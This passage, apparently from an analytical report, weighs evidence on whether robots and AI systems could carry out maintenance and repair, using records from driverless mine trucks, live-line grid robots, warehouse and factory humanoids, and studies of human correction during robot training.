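| Jobs attempted, and jobs withheld from the robot | A high score may come from easy jobs |
| Jobs completed without help | A supervisor may have finished the rest |
| Repeat faults on the same link | A repair may last only a day |
| Damage and disturbed neighbours | A repair may cause new faults |
| Human minutes per job | Supervision may take longer than the repair |

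The accounts of Meta's and Google's tests give none of them. The human minutes should include time spent watching, rescuing, charging and moving the robot. If a technician swaps a cable in 10 minutes and a robot takes 30 with someone watching throughout, using the robot triples the human labour, even if it completes every job.

Damage is easy to underestimate because one bad repair can lead to several more. Suppose each attempt fixes its fault with probability $s$ and creates an average of $c$ new faults nearby. If clearing one original fault and everything that follows from it takes $N$ attempts on average, those attempts must fix $1 + cN$ faults in total:

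$$sN = 1 + cN, \qquad N = \frac{1}{s-c}.$$

A robot that succeeds in 90% of its repair attempts and causes one new fault in every 20 attempts needs about 1.2 attempts for each original fault, counting repairs of the faults it causes. At the same success rate, it needs 2.5 attempts if it causes a new fault in every second attempt. If it causes nine new faults in every ten attempts, it creates faults as fast as it fixes them.

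Meta could compare robots and technicians fairly, at little expense, by having its software randomly assign suitable work orders to one or the other. Both would then face a similar mix of faults. The company could monitor each link and its neighbours for a month, and publish the results without revealing how the robot works.

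## Field evidence from mines and power grids

Open-pit mines have already rebuilt workplaces to suit machines on a large scale, as SoftBank plans to do with its data centre. Driverless trucks have carried ore commercially since 2008, on roads that the mine builds, maps and closes to most other traffic. A power company can't easily rebuild its grid this way, because the poles and substations are spread over a wide area and many are old. Mines provide far more evidence than grids, but almost all of it concerns driving. The small record from grids includes a few real repairs.

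### How a driverless haul truck works

A haul truck drives to an excavator, waits to be loaded, carries the load to a crusher or dump, tips it out and goes back. To automate this loop, the mine surveys its roads and enters them in a control system. The system gives each truck a destination and reserves the stretch of road ahead of it, which miners call the truck's permission line. Vehicles with drivers broadcast their position and have a screen that shows the reserved paths. The system also draws an invisible boundary around each of these vehicles, and a truck brakes if the boundary crosses its path. Laser scanners on the truck add another layer of protection.

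People in a control room handle the exceptions. A worker quoted in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) said that one controller looks after about 25 trucks on average.

Much of the safety of autonomous mining comes from keeping people and other vehicles away from the machines. *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice from the Department of Mines and Petroleum, the state's regulator at the time, recommends controlled entry points, separate parking areas and, where possible, separate roads for light vehicles.

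The code also recommends systems that shut down to a safe condition when some part fails. For example, a truck that loses its wireless connection stops where it is. This rule works well for haulage because a stationary truck is rarely dangerous. It works less well for repair, because a robot that stopped halfway through a pump change might leave a pipe open and the servers without a spare pump, and somebody would have to finish the job.

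The first commercial autonomous haulage system came well over a decade before vision-language-action models, so its success is mainly evidence of what engineers can do with a good map and a controlled site.

### Fleets, tonnes and hours

Komatsu put its 1,000th very large driverless truck into service in April, at a gold-mining operation in Nevada (Komatsu, 2026). Caterpillar had 690 driverless trucks in operation at the end of 2024, up from 100 in 2017, and wants more than 2,000 by 2030, according to International Mining's *Caterpillar sets out to hit over 2,000 autonomous mining trucks by 2030* (2025). The Chinese company CiDi had more than 1,700 vehicles at about 30 quarries and coal mines in July 2026, according to Nordqvist's *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines* (2026). A month later, CiDi said it had shipped more than 1,900 in total, according to Gonzalez's *CiDi reports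 1,900 autonomous mining trucks shipped as deployment scales* (2026).

These figures can't be added together to count working trucks, because Komatsu's is a running total that may include retired trucks, Caterpillar's is nearly two years old, and some trucks that CiDi has shipped may not be working yet. A world total of about 3,000 seems likely, compared with the 1,070 that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues give for 2022.

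Komatsu's customers have moved more than 11.5 billion tonnes with its autonomous trucks, according to *Komatsu becomes first OEM to commission 1,000 ultra-class autonomous haul trucks*. Heavy Equipment Guide's *Komatsu surpasses 10 billion tonnes of material autonomously hauled* reports that a fleet of about 750 trucks moved over 6 million tonnes a day. That is 8,000 tonnes a day per truck, or about 28 full loads for a truck that carries 290 tonnes. Converting existing trucks also works. At the Roy Hill iron mine in Australia, 78 converted trucks have moved over 500 million tonnes, according to The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026).

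Caterpillar's *Cat® MineStar™ Command for hauling manages the autonomous ecosystem* (2024) says its trucks have hauled 8.6 billion tonnes with no reported injuries. That would be about 34 million loads, assuming 250 tonnes each. By the $3/n$ rule, which estimates an upper limit on risk when no events have occurred in $n$ trials, the risk of an injury would be below about one in 11 million loads. No robot benchmark comes near this scale. RoboDojo, for example, gives each policy 180 trials.

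That bound is too generous, because the loads share roads and software and the seller counts only reported injuries. A driverless truck also has no driver to injure, so part of the safety record would be the same even if the truck drove no better than a person.

Customers keep paying, which suggests they have good reason to be satisfied. The mining company Fortescue adopted Caterpillar's system in 2012, and Caterpillar (2026) announced in March that the two companies had renewed the agreement for three mines.

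The number of autonomous trucks in use also supports Lee's view, in the debate with Cotra, that physical technology spreads slowly even when it works. Mines suit automation unusually well, but 18 years after the first commercial system, the world has only a few thousand of these trucks. Growth is still fast for heavy machinery. Caterpillar's fleet grew by about 32% a year from 2017 to 2024, and tripling it by 2030 would require growth of 20% a year.

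### Collisions and their causes

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues analysed 53 serious incidents involving driverless trucks between January 2010 and May 2021, using short summaries published by Western Australia's mining regulator. In 18 of them, a vehicle with a driver entered the path that the system had reserved for a truck, and seven of these ended in a collision. In another ten, trucks lost their grip on wet roads. The rest included a wireless failure, a worker accidentally switching a truck to manual mode, and a lightning strike.

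In 2014, one of the collisions caused minor injuries to the driver of a water cart, a vehicle that wets the roads. The control room had directed a truck to turn right and loop round to an excavator, across the cart's path. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* explains that the intersection and loop existed in the control system, but nobody had marked them on the ground. The truck was travelling at about 40 km/h when it detected the cart, and couldn't stop in time.

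The truck had followed its instructions, but the error was in a map that didn't match what drivers could see. An AI system that ran a plant from its records would have the same problem whenever someone had changed a valve without recording it.

Autonomous trucks also have trouble on wet roads, because the controller can slow them down but relies on people in the pit to report that the road is slippery. In March 2019, after heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar mine, an empty truck slid into the path of a loaded one. Nobody was nearby. Mining Technology gives the trucks' speeds as 14 and 27 km/h and notes that the state's code had no specific guidance on heavy rain. In some other slides the truck braked hard as designed, which Burgess-Limerick and colleagues think may have been the wrong response.

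Whether driverless trucks are safer overall depends on what one counts. BHP reported 75% fewer collision incidents at Jimblebar than at its mines without driverless trucks, according to AMSJ, an Australian mine-safety publication. *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) reports a smaller difference, based on 998 safety incidents of all kinds at a single mine. From the 2014 to the 2018 financial year, trucks with drivers averaged 968 incidents per million hours and driverless trucks averaged 866, or 11% fewer.

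Both findings could be right. Pascoe and colleagues found that the most common hazard for trucks with drivers was the driver's awareness, while for driverless trucks it was the condition of the road. A mine could therefore have far fewer collisions and still have many slides and sudden stops.

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues also cite the same research as showing that Jimblebar's overall incident rate fell by more than 90% over four years. This is harder to explain than the other two figures. If the incident rate for each type of truck had stayed constant, replacing every driver would have cut the total by only 11%. Most of the fall must have had some other cause, such as better roads, improvements to the system, more experienced staff or changes in what people reported.

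At 866 incidents per million hours, 25 trucks each driving 20 hours a day would have about 39 incidents in 90 days, or one every 2.3 days. Many would be minor, and newer systems may do better. But an AI system left in charge of the mine for those 90 days would have to deal with every incident, including any overturned trucks.

### The work left to people

In August 2025, the workers' union at Escondida, BHP's copper mine in Chile, reported that one driverless truck had hit a mechanical shovel and another had overturned (Cambero, Siniawski and colleagues, *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents*). BHP had just completed a five-year rollout of 33 trucks and eight drills in one part of the mine. BHP replied that one of the incidents happened in March, that nobody was exposed in the collision with the shovel, and that it had "totally eliminated" people's exposure while material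 moves in the pit. The union's leader pointed out that people still maintain roads in the area.

People also go in when a truck stops and won't restart. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes how two trucks stopped after a trailer that provided wireless coverage failed, and two workers went to drive them away. The trucks had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost their connection, but everyone assumed that the trucks had lost theirs and couldn't move. When staff deactivated the last disconnected vehicle, its protective boundary disappeared, and the trucks sounded their horns and drove off. One worker got into a cab and took control, and the other moved out of the way.

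This was a failure of isolation. The trucks had only paused, and the workers didn't notice the exterior lights that showed this. A robot sent to recover a truck would also need to check whether it was only paused. This might be easier for a robot than for a person, because the robot could read the truck's status directly from the control system.

Driverless trucks still need fuel, and their tyres, engines and brakes still need maintenance. Automation also adds equipment that can break, including sensors, computers and the wireless network. The code's chapter on maintenance covers scheduled inspections, servicing in the pit, recovering stopped trucks, and recalibrating and testing trucks after repairs, all of which people are expected to do.

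A simple calculation shows how much labour this leaves. Suppose each hour of driving requires $m$ hours of human work on trucks and roads, and one controller supervises $N$ trucks. Human labour per hour of driving then falls from $1 + m$ with drivers to

$$\frac{1}{N} + m$$

without them. If $m$ is 0.5, an invented figure, and $N$ is 25, labour falls from 1.5 hours to 0.54. Giving each controller 100 trucks instead of 25 would only reduce it to 0.51. After the drivers have gone, further progress depends almost entirely on $m$.

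Long service records for autonomous machines reflect the work of human mechanics as well as the software. Heavy Equipment Guide reports that ten Komatsu trucks have each run for 100,000 hours without a driver, equivalent to more than 11 years around the clock. A diesel truck needs fuel, new tyres and major repairs to run that long.

How long a mine could run unattended depends on the most frequent job that still needs a person. A large diesel truck needs fuel roughly once a day. Without a person or a machine to refuel the trucks, haulage would stop within about a day, however well they drove. A refuelling robot would remove that limit, but a rock on the road or a flat tyre might be the next thing to stop them.

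These jobs differ in difficulty. Refuelling is the closest to production work, because the mine can choose where the truck parks and fit every truck with the same fuel connector. A tyre change is also fairly standard, but the parts are very heavy and the nuts may have seized. Engine repair has all the problems of the pump and many more parts.

Clearing the road is mostly driving, so it may be the easiest to automate with existing methods. Komatsu already offers driverless water trucks that support road maintenance. Bulldozers are less automated. With one semi-automated system, the operator makes the first push by remote control, and the bulldozer repeats it up to 12 times before the operator has to reconnect. One person can supervise four of these bulldozers. In 2019, one of them collided with an excavator working behind its lane while a trainee was supervising three machines.

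Blasting requires drilling holes and then charging them. An autonomous drill moves to a planned position and bores a hole, and one mine reported drilling 37% faster after automation, according to Burgess-Limerick and colleagues. Charging the hole means lowering in a detonator and explosive, often through loose rock or water, and then connecting the detonators. Success with drills gives little evidence about this handling work. Similarly, a microphone might detect a worn conveyor roller, but that gives little evidence about replacing the roller, which means working under a heavy belt. *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), reported that across industries, most tasks that require robots to handle or assemble objects were still largely in the laboratory in February 2026.

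### Inspecting the grid

Power companies also find it easier to automate movement and observation than repair. Drones photograph lines, crawling robots travel along the wires, and wheeled robots patrol substations, where equipment changes the voltage and switches lines on and off. These machines can find a cracked part or a hot connection, but a crew then has to fix it.

A robot in Taizhou, in eastern China, tests insulators, the strings of discs that hold a live wire away from a metal tower. If enough discs lose their resistance, current can reach the tower. China Daily reports that technicians used to climb up and test every disc by hand, which took more than an hour on a 220-kilovolt tower, and that the robot cuts the time by nearly half. The utility had only just begun trials on live lines to check that the electric field doesn't disrupt the robot.

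The time saved is useful to the utility but doesn't show how accurate the robot is. Measuring accuracy would take a test with planted faults, as it would for Spot, the robot dog that looks for leaks in data centres.

### Live-line repairs

Crews often work on live power lines so that customers keep their supply. They may strip insulation from a wire, clamp on a new connection or replace an insulator. They work at height in protective equipment, and a mistake can be fatal. A live-line robot does the work at the wire while its operator stays at a distance.

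Chinese utilities have announced a series of such jobs. In December 2023, a robot in Guangzhou made its first on-site connection to a live line, under remote control through a mixed-reality system, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *National debut of MR teleoperated live-line operating robot "Wukong" in Guangzhou* (2023). China Daily's *Live-line work robot debuts in Tianshui, Gansu* (2026) describes another remotely controlled robot, which stripped insulation and fitted grounding rings to live wires. CRI's *State Grid Gannan Power Supply Company* (2026) reports that a robot in Gannan worked in the cold at about 3,000 metres above sea level. In what may be the simplest of these jobs, robots fitted bird repellents at two poles, according to PR Newswire's *State Grid Ningdong Power Pioneers Intelligent Live-Line Maintenance* (2026).

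The strongest evidence about repair comes from Zhenjiang, where staff used a robot to replace a damaged insulator on a 10-kilovolt line in August 2025. The robot finished in 20 minutes. China Daily's *State Grid Zhenjiang Power Supply Company deploys robot for live-line repair* (2025) describes it as a two-armed machine that can locate wires and plan its own movements.

This was an urgent fault on working equipment, and the robot replaced the broken part, so the task was closer to a real repair than the paper-towel roll in the Kuavo trials or any of RoboDojo's tasks. But staff had to diagnose the fault and bring the robot to the pole, and they presumably stayed to watch. Although the robot planned its own path, an operator may still have chosen the wire, approved each movement or been ready to take over if a clamp slipped.

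Like the DARPA Robotics Challenge, the two remotely controlled jobs tell us more about the robots' bodies than about AI.

These announcements provide little evidence of reliability. Four of the five describe the first job of its kind for that robot or company. At 95% confidence, one success in one attempt shows only that the success rate is at least 5%, and five successes in five attempts would show that it is at least 55%. These figures also assume that the announcements cover every attempt, but utilities have little reason to publicise failed ones.

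The examples also all come from China, mostly from branches of one company, State Grid. A robot trained on the company's standard fittings might struggle with older and more varied hardware in another country. The job at 3,000 metres tested transfer to thin, cold air, but a different clamp design could be a harder test.

Some of the handling work inside substations is closer to manufacturing than to repair. China Daily's *'Black technology' ensures power grid security during peak summer period* (2025) describes a robot that strips, welds and checks control cables during a renovation. New cable comes in known sizes, and a worker can bring it to the robot. The robot saves labour, but opening an old, stuck switch would be a much better test of repair ability.

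Yang reports in the South China Morning Post that State Grid has set aside 6.8 billion yuan (about $1 billion) for AI-enabled robots in 2026. It plans to deploy thousands of them for work ranging from inspecting remote substations to maintaining ultra-high-voltage lines. The budget is evidence of demand, but most of it could go to robots that only inspect.

A utility may also have good reason to buy a robot that is worse at the job than its crews, because a worker who touches the wrong wire may die. If a robot makes the same mistake, its operator is safe, though the utility may lose the robot and some customers may lose power. Adoption therefore doesn't show that robots are as skilled as people.

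A self-sufficient AI population would avoid some of this difficulty. Utilities work on live lines because customers want uninterrupted power. An AI system with a second power supply could switch off the damaged line, repair it slowly and turn it back on. It would still have to reach a broken pole after a storm and deal with whatever it found there.

### Automated operation and automated upkeep

Both industries automated operation long before maintenance. Their automated systems, like a data centre controller that starts a standby pump, can limit the effects of a fault until people arrive to repair it. On a grid, protective devices disconnect a damaged line within a fraction of a second, and then a crew drives out to repair it. In a mine, the system can send other trucks around one that has broken down, and then a mechanic goes to fix it.

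| | Driverless haulage | Live-line robots |
|---|---|---|
| Work | One task, repeated | Several short repair and installation jobs |
| Place | Mapped roads with controlled access | Scattered poles, often with old fittings |
| Public record | Billions of tonnes over 18 years | Announcements of individual jobs |
| Effect of an error | Usually a stop, sometimes a collision | Possibly a power cut or an injury |
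| Evidence about repair | Almost none | Some jobs are possible, at an unknown success rate |

The haulage record can support a strong claim about reliable operation with people on call, but not about unattended operation, because people refuel, repair and recover the trucks throughout. Mines automated driving first because each truck needed a driver all day, so the record doesn't suggest that AI would be bad at the other jobs.

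Mines would nevertheless be a good place to gather evidence about maintenance because they have so many similar machines. If each of Roy Hill's 78 trucks needed fuel once a day, a refuelling robot there could complete 2,995 jobs in 39 days. If the jobs were independent and none failed, that would be enough to support a claim of 99.9% reliability. A utility with one suitable insulator replacement a day would need more than eight years to complete as many jobs. However, the mine's result would apply mainly to one site and its trucks, while the utility's robot would have worked on thousands of different poles.

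## Deployment records from warehouses and factories

Warehouses and factories suit robots, as mines suit driverless trucks, because the owner controls the site and can arrange it around the machine. But a warehouse robot has to grip things as well as move them, so its record is more relevant to repair than a haul truck's.

In a review for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain graded individual tasks on five levels and found that most handling work was still in the laboratory in February 2026. They counted only robots that sense, decide and act without human control, which excludes most industrial robots in use. They based each task's grade on the robot that did it best.

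| Level | What robots have shown |
|---|---|
| Early research | Only fragments of the task |
| Significant limits in the lab | Individual skills, under severe constraints |
| Validated in the lab | Most of the task, with reasonable reliability, in controlled conditions |
| Pilot deployment | Real work, in a limited area or role |
| Production deployment | Commercial work of proven value that meets safety and quality standards |

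Even the top level allows people to help the robot, so it does not imply unattended operation.

### Five industrial tasks

Later evidence changes two of the five industrial grades, and neither by much.

| Task | Grade in February 2026 | Grade on later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items | Production deployment | The same |
| Sorting packages | Validated in the lab | Probably pilot deployment |
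| Connecting cables | Significant limits in the lab | The same in tight spaces; pilot deployment for easily reached connectors |
| Precise insertion | Significant limits in the lab | The same |
| Assembling furniture | Early research | The same |

The main example of picking is Vulcan, a nearly stationary robotic arm that Amazon uses to take goods from storage pods and stow them in compartments. It adjusts its grip for items ranging from books to bags of sweets and completes each operation about as fast as a person would. It works in an area closed to people and requests help with the rare item it can't handle.

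Rivière and Denain estimate, based on interviews with roboticists, that such warehouse robots are more than 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. At a hypothetical 300 items an hour, a robot would fail three times an hour at 99% and about once every three hours at 99.9%. Either rate is acceptable when staff are on the floor. Without staff, the robot would need a way to set the problem item aside and continue.

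Amazon may be moving towards more general software. In December, *The global humanoid robot index*, from the industry news site HumanoidMegaHub, reported in a headline that a 62-billion-parameter Amazon model was running on 500 robots. Amazon has more than a million robotic units, most with limited autonomy, so 500 would be about one in 2,000.

The grade for sorting packages rested on an hour of uncut video from the robot maker Figure. Its humanoid turned packages so that a scanner could read their barcodes, with a claimed accuracy of 95%, but worked at about a quarter of a person's speed. Long hours only partly compensate, since a robot working at that speed for 20 hours does about as much as a person does in five. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, has since reported that practical systems for handling, sorting and inspection are emerging in warehouses and electronics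 factories. That probably justifies a higher grade, though a market report is weaker evidence than a published success rate.

Rivière and Denain's demanding test of cable handling requires a robot to connect at least three types of cable inside a PC case, and the computer must then work. No robot had attempted it. However, the battery maker CATL claims that its humanoids insert connectors into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability. That would be impressive if true, because the connectors are on flexible cables, which twist and sag. No policy in RoboDojo earned any credit for plugging in a charger and its cable.

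The 99% success rate is stronger evidence if it comes from more insertions. Ninety-nine successes in 100 attempts would support a claim of only about 95% reliability, while the same rate over 100,000 attempts would leave little doubt about reliability on that production line. In March, Galbot, another robot maker, announced successful tests on CATL's lines, according to Counterpoint Research. Only part of this grade should rise, because a battery pack on a line is much easier to reach than a socket inside a crowded cabinet.

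The most surprising result has come from precise insertion. Physical Intelligence, the developer of π0, trained a robot to put a key in a lock and turn it. The man who set this challenge had thought it would require force sensing, but the robot used only cameras. He told Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that the method was to have someone teleoperate the robot through a task hundreds of times, then train a model on the recordings. The result is a reason to doubt predictions that robots can't do a job without a particular sensor. But the robot was about five times slower than a person, and its developers did not show it opening other locks. Across most of the challenge's tasks, success averaged around 52%. Kuavo later failed to insert even one column into a ring, which does not support a higher grade.

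Furniture assembly is still the task furthest from practical use. In the closest demonstration, a robot at Berkeley held planks in place while a person drove the screws. The most similar later test is the RoCo Challenge, where even the winner scored low at assembling gears.

### The longest runs

Most published records cover one simple job. These are among the better documented:

| Robot and place | Job | Amount of work | Reported result |
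|---|---|---|---|
| DYNA-1, in a test | Folding napkins | More than 850 in 24 hours | 99.4% success, no interventions |
| DYNA's robot, in a laundry | Folding towels | More than 200,000 in three months | 99% acceptable |
| Figure 02, at BMW | Loading sheet-metal parts | More than 90,000 in 11 months | Contributed to over 30,000 cars |
| Digit, at Schaeffler | Moving storage bins | About 25,000 | About 98% "operational accuracy" |
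| Xiaomi's humanoids, in its car plant | Fitting nuts | Three hours | 90.2% success |

DYNA Robotics' 24-hour napkin-folding run comes closest to unattended operation. Rivière and Denain report that no human intervened, though this presumably doesn't count supplying the napkins. With about five failures in 850 attempts, the run supports a claim of at least roughly 98.8% reliability, if the attempts were independent. The robot could carry on after each failure because a badly folded napkin doesn't affect the next one, whereas a cross-threaded bolt would affect the work that follows.

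The stated speed of DYNA's system, 60% of a human's, is harder to accept. The robot finished a napkin every 102 seconds, so a person would have to take about a minute to fold one. The comparison may leave out pauses.

The BMW figures come from Sellers (2026), in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) puts the deployment at 1,250 hours, so the robots loaded about 72 parts an hour. Even if one robot did all the work, it was on duty for only 16% of the roughly 8,000 hours in those eleven months, which left long gaps when people could service it. BMW has since begun testing a different humanoid in Leipzig and describes such robots as a supplement to its existing automation.

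Sellers takes the Schaeffler result from a filing that Digit's maker, Agility Robotics, submitted to the US financial regulator. A company has more reason to be careful in such a filing than in a promotional video. But "operational accuracy" could mean several things. If it means the share of bins that Digit moved correctly, Digit moved about 500 of the 25,000 incorrectly, and the errors could range from a crooked bin to a stopped line.

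Xiaomi's result is the most relevant to maintenance because the robot tests described earlier did not include fastening. New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Real-Work Evidence Tracker* reports that two robots fitted self-tapping nuts on a 76-second cycle. If each cycle was one attempt, a robot failed about once every 13 minutes.

A perfect score can also cover only the easy part of a job. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) describes eight robots from AGIBOT, the largest humanoid maker by shipments, that loaded and unloaded materials on a production line. The 100% success rate it quotes applies only to telling good products from faulty ones.

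### How many humanoids have jobs

Most new humanoids don't go to workplaces. The market research firm IDC counted close to 25,000 shipments in the first half of 2026, Sellers reports, and estimated that about 30% (about 7,500 robots) went into real-world work, up from 16% in 2025. The rest went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and government centres that collect training data.

Counterpoint Research uses narrower categories. It assigns 13% of just over 22,000 shipments to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing and logistics, or about 4,000 robots in all. A third firm counted 19,100 shipments, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026), so even the total is uncertain.

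These are counts of deliveries. A factory may run its new robot every shift, keep it to show visitors or abandon it after a trial, so 4,000 is better read as an upper limit on how many of that half-year's humanoids do paid industrial work. Over 16,000 more shipped in the third quarter, but Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) attributes most of the growth to parks, shops and other public places. The number of humanoids is one of the signs of progress that Lee would watch, but it is therefore rising much faster than the evidence that they can do industrial work.

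Customers are still cautious. Toyota's Canadian subsidiary tested three Digits for a year before contracting for a total of seven, according to Live in the Future's blog post *The Humanoid Robot Industry Shipped 13,000 Units Last Year*. In November, the logistics company GXO agreed to roll out up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo humanoids over four years, only if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). The advisory firm Gartner expects fewer than 20 companies to use humanoids in production in manufacturing or supply chains through 2028, Sellers reports.

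### From production to repair

All of these jobs are production work, and the results give some idea of how much harder repair would be.

The nuts that Xiaomi's robots handled were presumably clean and undamaged, and the robots still failed in about one attempt in ten. Production robots can also reject a bad part and take another, while a repair robot has to deal with the damaged part that prompted the job.

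Production robots also rely on known positions. Fortune (2026) quotes an analyst who calls humanoids "dependent on highly structured environments" and fragile in operation.

Training a robot for a task is easier to justify when the task is repeated often. Physical Intelligence says it collected less than nine hours of data for most of the tasks in the key-and-lock challenge. Spread over BMW's 90,000 parts, nine hours of demonstrations would come to about a third of a second per part. But a pump that fails once every two years and takes four hours to change would need only eight hours of work over four years, less time than the demonstrations would take. A company with thousands of identical pumps could still justify collecting the data, but not for every unusual fault.

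Transfer, the ability to apply learned skills to new conditions, matters more in repair than in factory work, because a factory can often manage without it by keeping everything the same. Rivière and Denain consider transfer the main bottleneck for robots generally, and warn against assuming it unless a developer has tested it. Records from a factory that never changes its parts are no evidence of whether its robot could handle different ones.

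### Grading models from their papers

A company choosing a robot model can't wait for an 11-month trial of each candidate. Kube and colleagues tried to assess readiness from publications instead. Their survey found that even the best models met only a fraction of its industrial criteria.

The survey's 149 criteria break down eleven requirements drawn from writing about industrial robots. Applying every criterion to all 324 models took 48,276 decisions, far too many for a few experts to make by hand, so the survey relied on a language model and a process designed to be conservative.

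Their survey also ranks methods of control by how much engineering they need. The five levels, from bottom to top, are fixed routines, routines that adjust to sensors, systems that learn one specialised job, broadly trained models that adapt with little extra work, and generalists that can take on a new task from instructions or a demonstration, as a human worker does. Kube and colleagues place today's robot models at the fourth level, but unusual repairs would often require the fifth.

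Grading models from papers can underestimate them, because a paper covers only what its writers wanted to publish. If a model meets 60% of the criteria but its paper gives evidence for only half of those, a conservative grader would award 30%. Academic researchers may have no reason to discuss emergency stops or installation costs, and a company that has solved these problems may keep the solution secret. The low scores are good evidence that published research neglects industrial needs, but much weaker evidence that the models can't meet those needs.

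Errors in the other direction are also possible. A paper can describe a safety feature that fails in use, and even a careful reading of the paper would not reveal the failure. Kube and colleagues also grade models, whereas a factory uses a model together with a gripper, safety equipment and custom software. If those parts are well engineered, the robot could be useful even with a mediocre model.

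### Deployment-evidence cards

Better reporting would help with some of this. In *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, Ando, who works at Panasonic, distinguishes evidence that a robot can do a task from evidence that a site can install the robot, recover it after errors, update it and keep it safe. Ando proposes that every robotics paper include a short *deployment-evidence card*.

The card would give the robot's body, the site, the length of the test and the number of trials. It would also list:

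- the number and type of human interventions, and the time spent on teleoperation
- the effort needed for setup and calibration
- typical and worst-case delays, and energy use
- the safety monitor, and what the robot does when something goes wrong
- conditions under which nobody should use the robot

Researchers would write "not measured" for anything they hadn't measured. This would be easy, since it requires no new experiment, and it would stop readers from assuming that an unreported result was good. A card for CATL's humanoids would show whether the 99% figure came from 100 insertions or 100,000, and how often a worker straightened a cable first.

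Ando would make safety, security, accountability, control of software updates and the ability to recognise unsuitable conditions pass-or-fail requirements, rather than average everything into one score. A robot that failed any of them would not count as ready, however good its task success. For the pump, a robot that skipped the voltmeter check would not be ready even with a 99% success rate.

It is not yet clear whether the cards would predict anything. Ando suggests collecting them at the start of pilot projects and checking whether robots with better profiles later need fewer interventions and have fewer serious failures. If not, the measures should change. The cards also depend on honest reporting, and a company could fill one in perfectly for its best site while publishing nothing about the others.

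### Which results become public

Selective publication can make poor robots look excellent. If 20 companies each run ten trials of a robot that fails one job in five, there is a 90% chance that at least one company gets a perfect score. If only that company publishes, readers see ten successes out of ten and none of the other companies' failures.

Interesting Engineering contrasts BMW's measured results with the lack of a figure from a company whose chief executive has heavily promoted humanoids. The company may be concealing a bad result, but it may also have commercial reasons for secrecy.

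The choice of site adds a second bias, because companies use robots where they expect them to succeed. Vulcan's reliability figures therefore apply to the goods and storage pods for which Amazon chose it. The longest records, such as the one covering 90,000 parts, also come from projects that survived. ABI Research, another market research firm, says most robotics projects fail during integration, commissioning and scaling.

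Deployment records can also make robots look less capable than they are, because they only cover robots that factories chose to use. Rivière and Denain point out that a purpose-built machine will usually beat a flexible robot at a single repeated task, so a factory may turn down a robot that works. Few owners would pay for a robot that can change a pump that rarely breaks when they already employ a technician. The shortage of commercial repair robots therefore partly reflects low demand, and an AI system operating without people would not have a technician to use instead.

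According to Sellers, employers pay about $500,000 to try Agility's robot, Digit, in their own operations. Agility could publish the share of these employers who then buy robots, and the reasons the others give for stopping, without naming any customers. This would reduce the uncertainty about Digit more than another 100,000 bins at a site where it already works.

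## Remote operators and the measurement of human help

Robot makers usually describe human help as temporary. People steer the first robots, a policy learns from the recordings, and people then step in less and less often. If the help fell to zero, the robots would run unattended. Outsiders would need a record of all the help to judge whether that is likely, but companies rarely publish one.

### Learning from corrections

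After a policy has learned from recordings of teleoperation, it attempts the task while a person watches, ready to take over. The person's corrections show it how to recover from mistakes that are rare in the recordings because skilled operators seldom make them. The developer trains the next version on these corrections and repeats the cycle.

In *I3L* (2026), a study of mobile robots, the amount of human help fell in each of four rounds, and the final policies completed each task without help at least 90% of the time. *AutoIntervene* (2026) raised the average success rate on seven tasks by 49 percentage points in two rounds.

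Speed can keep improving after the success rate has levelled off. $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ (2025) describes a successor to π0 that soon folded laundry successfully almost every time. Its throughput, the number of jobs it finished per hour, still rose by 50% as it learned from its own attempts without human corrections. Assembling boxes took more human help. Each round used 600 attempts without corrections and 360 with them, and throughput doubled only after the second round.

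*Mulligan* (2026) shows how much an operator can contribute to a high success rate. During training on three real tasks, one of which was threading a nut, the robot and operator together completed 98% of 1,009 attempts, although the early policies had low success rates on their own. This suits a factory, because the work gets done while the policy learns, but anyone who saw only the 98% would greatly overestimate what the robot can do alone.

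Some researchers are trying to automate the corrections too. In *Skill-Space Shooting for Autonomous Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), one AI model detects when the robot needs correcting, with 71% to 83% accuracy, and another selects a stored skill to fix the problem. The skills repaired 70% to 77% of the failures the first model correctly flagged. By the paper's calculation, three tries would repair 97% to 99% of them, but this assumes the tries are independent.

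A model also judges whether the robot has finished the task, and is right 90% to 95% of the time. That may be good enough for collecting training data, where a few wrong labels do limited harm. In an unattended plant, however, a leaking pump could go back into service because the model wrongly judged the repair complete.

### Thirty unfamiliar homes

These success rates are for tasks on which the robots had already received corrections, so they are weak evidence of how the robots would perform at new sites. Figure, the company whose humanoids loaded parts at BMW, ran a better test of transfer in September 2026. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and put its robots to work there without any new training.

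The robots had practised the three chores elsewhere, but Figure collected no data in these homes and used toys, towels and bedding that were absent from the training data for the chores. The policy for each chore stayed the same in every home. Figure also tested policies that had the same practice but had not first learned from Index, its large collection of recordings of human behaviour. A summary on a Korean programming forum, *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), gives the counts:

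| Chore | Required for success | With Index | Without Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a bed | Pillows and duvet in place, duvet flat | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| Fold towels | Four towels folded and in a basket | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Tidy a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| All three | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

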